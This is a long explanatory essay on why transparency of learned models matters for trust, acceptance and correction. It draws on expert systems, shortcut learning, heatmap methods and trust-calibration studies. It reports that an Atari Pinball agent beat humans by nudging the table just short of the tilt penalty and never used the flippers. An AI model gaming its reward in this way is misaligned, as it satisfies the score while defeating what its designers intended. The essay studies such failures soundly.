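# Why the transparency of learned models matters for trust, acceptance and correction, and how far it extends to reinforcement learning

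## The argument for transparency and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which engineers let a training procedure adjust a model until it fits a set of data or earns a high score, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. The finished model may work very well even though no one has written down what it learned. Transparency is the degree to which a person can find out what a model has learned and why it gives a particular output, and opacity is the lack of transparency. The field of explainable AI tries to make opaque models more transparent.

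A compact statement of it comes from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their abstract opens with five claims:

1. Even experts can find it hard to tell what a model has learned.
2. This hampers trust in models and acceptance of them.
3. It also obstructs correction.
4. Models therefore need to be transparent.
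5. Researchers have done much to make classifiers transparent and little for reinforcement learning agents.

Claims 1 to 3 are factual, and any of them could be false while the others are true. For instance, the public might trust a model that no expert can read, or an engineer might repair a fault by retraining on better data without learning what caused it. Claim 4 is a recommendation, and it follows only if transparency brings trust, acceptance and correction, and if no easier method would work as well.

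Van der Waa and colleagues give practical reasons for transparency. A designer who knows why a model performs badly on some data can start on a better-informed repair. Users, who are mostly not experts, want to know why a model gave a certain output even when it performs well. In defence and health care, inappropriate trust in an output can do substantial harm. Raising trust is easily confused with making it appropriate. Appropriate trust, called calibrated trust, rises and falls with the model's reliability. An explanation that made people trust a bad model more would raise trust but make it less calibrated.

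Acceptance is the willingness of users, institutions or regulators to use a model. A model can be accepted without being trusted, since a hospital may install a system that its doctors doubt. Correction is a deliberate change to a model that removes a particular fault, which is narrower than raising its average score. Van der Waa and colleagues rely on earlier work for most of the argument. They contribute a method for explaining an agent's behaviour and a pilot survey of which explanations people prefer, and they leave the effect on trust to a later study.

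### Classifiers and reinforcement learning agents

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign each input to a class. A spam filter, for example, is trained on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Every example comes with a right answer, and training moves the model's output towards it. Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights.

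A reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns by trial and error, without being given the right answers. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The action affects both, so it also influences which choices are available later. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is called its policy, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network too. Training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward over time.

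"Over time" has an exact meaning. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually discounted. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards on the coming steps and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 on each of its first two steps and 10 on the third, and the discount factor is 0.9. The return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

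The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and then follows its policy. For example, the same agent might have to choose between the path just described and a shorter one that gives a reward of 5 immediately and then ends. The first step of the long path has a Q-value of 6.2 and the short path has 5, so an agent that picks the higher value takes the long path, even though its first reward is negative. If the reward of 10 arrives only 80% of the time, and the agent otherwise gets nothing, the Q-value of the long path drops to −1.9 + 0.8 × 8.1 = 4.58, and the agent picks the short path. It also picks the short path if the 10 is certain but the discount factor is cut to 0.5, because the long path is then worth only −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1.

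A person can ask whether a classifier's single label is right and what in the input led to it. The first step down the long path has no label marking it as right. The step brings an immediate loss, so justifying it depends on later rewards, how likely they are, how much they are discounted, and what the policy will do afterward.

Van der Waa and colleagues use the example of an agent on a grid that has to reach a goal while avoiding fatal squares and another actor that can end its run. The agent works with coordinates and numerical rewards. None of these corresponds to the idea of a pursuer, so a person who asks why the agent took a longer route can't readily find the answer in them.

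Claim 5 is out of date in one respect. In 2018, Van der Waa and colleagues could point to only a few methods for RL agents, whereas *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences of actions. The survey attributes this pattern to the influence of research on classifiers. These counts don't measure how well the methods work.

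### The precedent of expert systems

People wanted programs to explain their conclusions before today's learned models existed. In the 1970s, much work in artificial intelligence went into expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from if-then rules their builders had collected from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them.

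MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a 1984 chapter by the program's builders, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group noticed that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY. Typing WHY repeatedly traced the reasoning up to the program's overall goal, and a companion command, HOW, traced its other branches downward.

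The group had also read a 1973 essay by Gorry, whose team at MIT had built a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but Gorry still thought it too limited. He argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it had to set out the steps and facts behind a conclusion in terms a physician could understand, so that the expert could correct whichever was wrong. Gorry thus made the claim about correction 45 years before van der Waa and colleagues. MYCIN's builders added the claim about acceptance, which seemed to them "immediately intuitive". *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, states it in its first sentence, which holds that experts and laypeople would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe listed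 four uses for explanations: finding errors while building the system, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them.

Teach and Shortliffe provided evidence for the intuition in 1981 with a survey of 146 physicians, reported in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, at 1.42, ahead of being portable and flexible (1.14). The demand that the system never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, but this was a demand for perfection, so the low score doesn't show that physicians thought accuracy unimportant. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a system as good as a human expert but would reject one that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate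 it was.

The survey measured what physicians said they wanted from systems that few of them can have used. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, 41% of whom replied. The survey is good evidence of stated preferences in one place, but weaker evidence of what doctors would do with an accurate program that gave no explanations.

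Expert systems also differ from learned models in that people wrote their rules. MYCIN's explanations could therefore be printouts of its rules, and claim 1 did not apply. Even so, MYCIN often answered users' questions badly. A simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. The rules also left out the underlying mechanism, so a student could read all of them without learning why a conclusion followed from its premises.

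### What kind of transparency, and for whom

By the 2010s the demand for transparency had moved to learned models, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked what people wanted from it. One answer was trust, which can mean several things. If it only means confidence that a model will perform well, a demonstrably accurate model deserves trust without any explanation. Trust might instead be a feeling of ease with a model one understands, whether or not the understanding serves a purpose. It might mean confidence that a model will do well on the real objective where that differs from the one used in training. For example, people may trust a crime-forecasting model to make accurate predictions without trusting it to allow for racial bias in its data. Or it might mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong.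 By this reasoning, people lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they err too, but if it fails on cases they find easy, there is always a reason to keep a human in charge.

Lipton also distinguishes three levels of transparency, a word he reserves for models that are readable by design rather than explained afterwards. At the first level, a person can work through the whole calculation by hand in reasonable time. At the second, each part of the model has a plain meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". At the third, mathematicians understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution. Simple kinds of model are not always transparent in these senses. A deep decision tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. In a linear model, which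 adds up weighted inputs, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on old age and infancy.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, such as a sentence, a picture, or a set of similar cases. It lets developers keep an opaque model without losing accuracy, but the account may be merely plausible. One of Lipton's examples is an RL system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose the actions while a second learned to produce explanations by imitating those of human players. Such text can sound sensible and have little to do with how the first model chose. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, treat a small decision tree as transparent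 and say that a deep neural network needs an outside tool to explain it. They reserve the term "justification" for an argument that a decision is correct, which need not be connected to how the model reached it.

Lipton confined his analysis to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, because it dominated practical applications at the time. He suggested reinforcement learning for future work, and expected that an agent's ability to learn the effects of its actions would meet some, but not all, of the aims behind the demand for interpretability.

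Who needs the explanation is a further question, and Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, makes it the basis of his account. He separates the developer, who builds a system, from the deployer, who owns and releases it, and from the user. He then lists eight purposes that transparency can serve:

| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Developer | To debug or improve the system |
| User | To get a sense of what the system does, predict it in new circumstances and build trust |
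| Society | To become comfortable with its strengths and limits |
| User | To check a single decision and challenge it, for example on credit |
| Expert or regulator | To audit a decision in detail, for example after a crash |
| Safety testers | To monitor the system and test it against standards |
| User | To feel comfortable enough to keep using it |
| User | To take some action, such as buying a product |

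The claim about correction belongs mainly in the developer's row, while trust appears in several of the users' rows and acceptance also involves regulators and society at large. Some of these purposes need a global explanation of how the system works overall, and others need a local explanation of a single decision. A technical readout may be useful to a developer looking for a fault but would mean nothing to a rejected loan applicant.

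In the last two rows the user is the audience but the deployer is the beneficiary. Weller cites a 1978 experiment to show how little content such an explanation may need. Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue at a library copying machine. The requests succeeded 60% of the time with no reason, 94% with a real reason (being in a rush) and 93% with the empty reason that the person had to make copies. Agreeing to a small favour is not the same as trusting a model, but a deployer could similarly soothe users with empty explanations. Even a faithful explanation may have been chosen from many because it suited the deployer's interests.

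Weller also warns against treating transparency as a goal in itself, which is directly relevant to the step to claim 4. People often call transparency critical for self-driving cars when their actual goal is safety. He thinks it might make sense to go ahead with such a car without full transparency if it passed tests like those for aircraft autopilots and accidents were extremely rare in practice. He also thinks that effort spent on understanding the car completely might do more good if it went into making the car safer.

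## Why experts cannot tell what a model has learned

The engineers who train a neural network can look up every number in it but, according to Claim 1, may still not know what it has learned. Their usual evidence is the network's weights and its test score, and neither shows this well.

### Weights and test scores

In a linear model, each input feature has one weight, which is the same for every input. In a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, the features that matter can change from one input to the next. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with measurements of iris flowers. The linear classifier always tells the species apart by sepal width, while the nonlinear one uses a different combination of sepal width and length for each flower. Similarly, a deep network may recognise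 one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails.

A single unit shows why the weights of such a model are hard to read. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, subtracts 1, and passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if the second input is 1, but has no effect if the second input is 0. The weight on the first input is 1 in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the weight whether that input matters. In the next layer, the unit's output may count for or against a class. One of the game-playing networks that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, which is tiny by current standards, has about 1.7 million weights.

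Developers typically use a standard test, in which they check a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. The test measures how often the model is right on such data, regardless of what the model bases its answers on. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on this test.

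The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data therefore determine only this difference. A disease with β = 1.3 and D = 1 grows at a rate of 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and D = 10. At the peak, however, the first disease has about 3% of the population infected at once and the second about 40%. In the simulations, the fitted values of β and D depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

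The same thing happened with real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up weighted genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a developer can pick any one variant from a cluster with little effect on test performance. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 such selections to predict the pressure inside the eye, using data from a mostly British group. The 1,000 predictors did about equally well on British test data but varied far more on people classed as non-British. Performance on the British data barely predicted performance on the non-British data (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups). All of these predictors were linear, so their weights were as easy to read as a model's weights can be.

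Changing only the random seed can make a deep network behave differently, even when its test score barely changes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the seed. The copies scored 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a spread of only 0.11 points. The researchers ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs, on sets of models like this one in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In every field, they found models with nearly equal test scores that behaved differently on the stress tests.

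Models can pick up the wrong features because of underspecification, but also because those features help predict the labels in the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so a model had to use it to get the best possible score on that data. An expert who studied the images closely might have foreseen this. But when a procedure is underspecified, an expert who knows the data, the code and the score may still not know what the model learned, because that can depend on the seed.

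### Tracing an output back to the input

The ink was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. To look for shortcuts, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the score f(x) that a network gives to a class for an input x and divides it among the pixels. If Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p, the shares must add up to the score:

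Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

The division runs backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. A unit i in the lower layer therefore receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, typically the output of i multiplied by the weight between them.

Suppose the score is 10 and two units in the layer below contributed 6 and 4. The first unit got two-thirds of its input from pixel 1 and one-third from pixel 2, so it passes them 4 and 2. The second got one-quarter from pixel 2 and three-quarters from pixel 3, so it passes them 1 and 3. The three pixels end up with 4, 3 and 3, which add up to 10. Colouring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap, which is one kind of saliency map.

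The sum rule does not determine how to divide the relevance at each step. Lapuschkin and colleagues used several variants of the second formula for different models and layers, which differ, for example, in how much negative evidence they show. A heatmap therefore depends partly on choices by the person who computes it. It also marks a place in the image without showing what about that place mattered.

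### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that was a long-standing benchmark for recognising 20 classes of object. They compared a deep network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image as statistics and gives these to a linear model. The deep network was better overall, but on horses it scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45% in average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks images with horses above other images.

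In the heatmaps, the deep network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on the lower left corner of certain images, where a small tag gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

They confirmed the finding by editing the images. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's output. The final stage of that classifier was linear, but its weights applied to patch statistics that people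 cannot interpret, so reading the weights would not have revealed the tag.

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

### Sorting heatmaps by machine

Someone has to look at heatmaps one by one, which is slow for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It has four steps:

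1. Compute a heatmap for each image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, which was 20 × 20 squares in these experiments.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it. Record the links in a matrix W, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and put the number of links of each heatmap on the diagonal of a second matrix, D. Then compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.
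4. Since real groups usually overlap a little, look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. The jump suggests how many distinct groups there are, and a person then inspects them.

SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse predictions: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. Sorting the photographs themselves did not separate these groups, because the tag takes up so few pixels.

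SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, which had done well on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this.

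They again checked by altering the padding. Filling the bands with random noise lowered the score for "aeroplane" more than any other change did, while plain sky-blue bands raised it for pictures that contained no aeroplane. The network did not mainly depend on the padding to recognise aeroplanes, but the fault could still cause false alarms in a camera system pointed at an empty sky.

### The Pinball agent

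The third case is a reinforcement learning agent trained to play the Atari game Video Pinball. Its network took in the last four frames of the game and estimated the Q-value of each possible action. The agent scored better than human players, but it never used the flippers at the bottom of the table, which players normally use to keep the ball in play. Instead, it moved the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty that ends a ball.

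The heatmaps helped to show how the agent played. At first they showed relevance on the ball and on a pipe at the top right, which awards an extra ball after four passes. The agent guided the ball through this pipe exactly four times, and the heatmaps also showed relevance on the icons that count the passes. The agent then moved the ball to a pipe on the left and sent it through repeatedly for points. The heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers at any point in the game.

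This differs from the case of the horse tag because the agent was given a score to maximise and did so. Its method would fail on a physical table, which would tilt after a few strong nudges, or if an update to the game limited nudging. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that without heatmaps, a person would need to watch far more games to notice that the agent ignores the flippers. They did not test this on viewers, and the nudging is visible on the screen.

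In the game Breakout, a similar agent had a weakness that did not show in its score. It had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall and bounce the ball around above it, as human experts do. But if it lost the ball late in the game, it often failed to press the button that launches a new one. Instead, it kept trying to move the paddle right, and because the picture stayed the same, it kept choosing the same action. The game continued only because the researchers made the agent choose a random action 10% of the time.

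### Testing the tools on planted shortcuts

These cases show that experts can miss what a model has learned and that heatmaps sometimes reveal it, but not how often heatmaps succeed, because the researchers chose which cases to present. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured this by planting the shortcuts themselves. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag on the X-rays.

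The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and identify dog breeds from photographs. In the training images, they marked one class with a signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the marked class, they counted it as relying on the signal. They counted a network as normal if the figure stayed below 10% for all classes and signals.

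Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of post hoc explanation:

- **Feature attribution** gives each pixel a score for its effect on the output. They tried four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation was not among them.
- **Concept activation** measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images, such as a set of X-rays with tags.
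- **Training point ranking** lists the training images that most influenced the result for a given image.

The study evaluated feature-attribution methods by comparing heatmaps on an index of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. When a network relied on the tag and the image contained one, the bone-age heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, they scored at most 0.21. The methods could therefore confirm a visible shortcut but not a diffuse one.

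The engineer in the example may never look at an image with a tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared heatmaps of untagged images from networks that relied on the tag with heatmaps from normal networks. On the bone age task, the similarity was 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. They conclude that the methods would not alert a user to the shortcut. The lower figures allow a milder conclusion, since those heatmaps did differ. But a user with only one network has no normal one to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

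Feature attribution also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave normal networks images with a tag, the heatmaps often highlighted the tag even though these networks did not use it. The heatmaps' similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. Concept activation was less prone to this error. It detected the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, but missed the blur even when the user tested for it. Ranking training images helped only if the user started with an image that contained the shortcut.

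Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The median answers were as follows.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
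| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. But even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. That difference is enough to make someone hesitate, but they would still not know what was wrong. The participants included 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field.

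Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied three of them to a model that looks for security flaws in program code. The function name "wcscpy" counted toward the model's verdict according to the first method, against it according to the second, and hardly at all according to the third. The usual way to settle such disputes is to delete the features that a method marks as important and measure how far the model's score falls. In one example, deleting the top fifth of the words chosen by two methods cut the score by about 72%, but deleting a random fifth cut it by 88%. Random deletion explains nothing about the model, so a test that can rate it above explanation methods is not a good test of faithfulness. One likely reason for the result is that code with words deleted no longer resembles anything the model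 was trained on.

He and colleagues devised a better test. They gradually trained a model to respond to a known trigger and checked whether the explanations gave more weight to the trigger as the model came to depend on it. Some methods did well, including Integrated Gradients, which Adebayo and colleagues had also tested. The two results are compatible, because a method can track a feature that the researchers know about and still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

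### Where shortcut detection stands

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, sorts methods for detecting shortcuts into four families, each of which relies on assumptions, human knowledge or additional information. Methods that study a model's performance usually assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended features and that some training examples lack the shortcut. Methods that alter the input generally need someone who knows which alterations to try, although one automatic version removes bands of image frequencies one after another. Explanation methods need an expert to judge what they highlight. Causal methods need information such as the results of interventions or data from several environments.

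The survey also explains why detecting shortcuts can't be left entirely to a machine. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of birds into land birds and water birds by looking at the background. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by appearance, but it is legitimate if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case appearance is the shortcut. The pictures and labels could be identical in both cases, so a person has to decide which features are legitimate.

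More recent work looks for shortcuts in models trained on other kinds of data. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) examines classifiers of encrypted network traffic, and *UNMASK* (2026) examines text classifiers and includes a causal check on the shortcuts it finds. Such a check, which the edited horse pictures also provided, is important because heatmaps often raise false alarms.

The most encouraging result comes from audio classifiers. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that looks for concepts that recur in explanations of a classifier's decisions. Its developers planted five misleading correlations in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and also found the last, wind, but described it only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms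 for models that had learned no shortcut. The method did better than the gradient methods in 2022, but the test covered only five correlations, which the developers had chosen themselves. They expect the method to find subtler shortcuts as AI models that interpret audio improve.

In most of these tests, a planted shortcut is either present or absent, whereas in real data a misleading feature may occur in only a few examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varies how often the shortcut occurs. A coloured patch is added to a share of the dog pictures in a training set, in 17 stages from none to all, and then to pictures of ships to see whether the model calls them dogs. Such tests can show how strong a shortcut must be before a method detects it. They don't show how many shortcuts a method would miss in an ordinary model, where nobody knows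 in advance which shortcuts exist. Blind audits, in which one team hides a fault and another searches for it, are closer to that situation, and researchers have run them on language models.

### How far the first claim holds

The evidence supports the first claim as van der Waa and colleagues worded it, that experts can find it hard to tell what a model has learned, but not the stronger claim that they can't find out. In every case above, someone eventually did, usually by forming a suspicion and changing the input to test it. These cases don't show how many shortcuts remain undiscovered, and most of the detailed evidence comes from image classifiers.

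A model may have learned the right thing even if experts cannot say what it has learned. The deep network in the PASCAL experiment recognised horses from the horses themselves, and would have done so without anyone computing a heatmap. But the cases show that a high test score is not enough to distinguish such a model from one that relies on tags.

The claim also does not show that people need to see inside a model to protect themselves from its faults. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) mentions a model that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Testing it on X-rays from a new hospital could have exposed the problem without any explanation of its decisions. The hospital would then have had good reason not to use the model but would not have known what to repair.

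## Whether transparency leads people to trust the right models

The argument's second claim is that opacity hampers trust. Trust is useful only when it is calibrated, so transparency helps only if it leads people to trust reliable models more and unreliable ones less.

### Felt trust, reliance and discrimination

People report felt trust, for instance on a questionnaire, and show reliance through their actions, such as accepting a model's answer or moving their own estimate towards it. Either is calibrated if it rises and falls with the model's reliability. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies, reports in its preliminary results that researchers usually measure trust by self-report, rarely with standard scales, and often measure reliance by behaviour.

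Misplaced reliance causes damage. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives the example of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed after the pilots kept relying on the autopilot even though an altimeter had failed.

One measure of calibration in decisions is discrimination, the rate at which people accept right advice minus the rate at which they accept wrong advice:

discrimination = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

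Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and people accept 70% of each. Explanations then raise both rates to 90%. People accept 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, but discrimination is still zero. The last column of the table assumes that each question has two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one.

| Acceptance | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Final answers right (of 100) |
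|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all | 56 | 14 | 0 | 62 |
| 90% of all | 72 | 18 | 0 | 74 |
| 90% of right, 40% of wrong | 72 | 8 | 50 points | 84 |

In the second row, accuracy has risen by 12 points although people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would do better by accepting every answer from the model, which would give 80 right answers. They beat the model only in the third row. If an experiment reports only that accuracy was higher with explanations, readers can't tell whether its result resembles the second row or the third.

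Measuring discrimination also requires a comparison group that gets the same advice without explanations. A person who ignores the model and answers 85% of two-choice questions correctly will agree with about 85% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. This person would score about 70 points on discrimination without using the advice.

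### What people report

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled results on felt trust. They started with 1,305 search results from three databases and kept 90 studies that reported the necessary statistics. Sixty of these measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 with interviews and observation of users. A random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation differs from study to study, gave an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218.

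This correlation is weak. Its square is about 0.04, so explainability is associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. The interval may also be too narrow. The paper's text gives the correlation as 0.194, with a test statistic less than half the size of the one in its table, and that smaller statistic would imply an interval about twice as wide.

The studies behind this average differ widely. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that roughly 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, so the standard deviation is about 0.095. If the true correlations are normally distributed, 95% of them lie within 1.96 × 0.095 of the average, a range from about 0.01 to just under 0.4. The link between explainability and felt trust therefore ranges from almost none to moderate, depending on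 the setting. This variation is unsurprising, because the 90 studies covered everything from decision trees to deep networks and from interface design to data governance.

A correlation between transparency and trust also doesn't measure whether people trust the right models. When an explanation exposes a bad model and people stop trusting the model, transparency has worked, but the correlation falls. Atf and Lewis acknowledge this when they cite Rudin and colleagues, who hold that interpretable models only let users judge for themselves and may well create distrust.

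A positive correlation can also arise for bad reasons. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites experiments in which people trusted a model's recommendations more just because they came with an explanation, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was. The library users who let someone jump the queue for a reason that explained nothing behaved similarly.

### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

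*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a post hoc method called LIME, describes a well-known experiment in which trust fell. To explain a classifier's output for one input, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a small linear model that matches the classifier near the original input. Its weights indicate which words or image regions most influenced the output.

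The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, looked at the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, and answered again.

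| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing the explanations, and they could say why. But no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and nobody judged a good classifier. Trust would also have fallen if explanations simply made people more suspicious of any model. More students named the snow after seeing the explanations, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

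Another experiment in the paper asked people to choose between a better model and a worse one. Two classifiers sorted texts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned from raw newsgroup posts, where it could use author names and message headers, and the other from posts with many of these clues removed. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test and the second 88.6%, but on web pages that the researchers collected separately, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for a few documents and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They were good at picking the second, whereas anyone going by the standard test would have picked the first.

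This is good evidence that explanations can direct trust to the better model, but the task suited them because a person who knows a little about religion can see that an author's name is a poor clue to a text's subject. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, the faulty model lost only one point out of five when participants saw heatmaps without a warning. Most users of a model also have to decide whether to accept a particular answer, which is different from choosing between two models.

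### Pricing apartments with a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied such decisions while keeping the model's predictions the same for everyone. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

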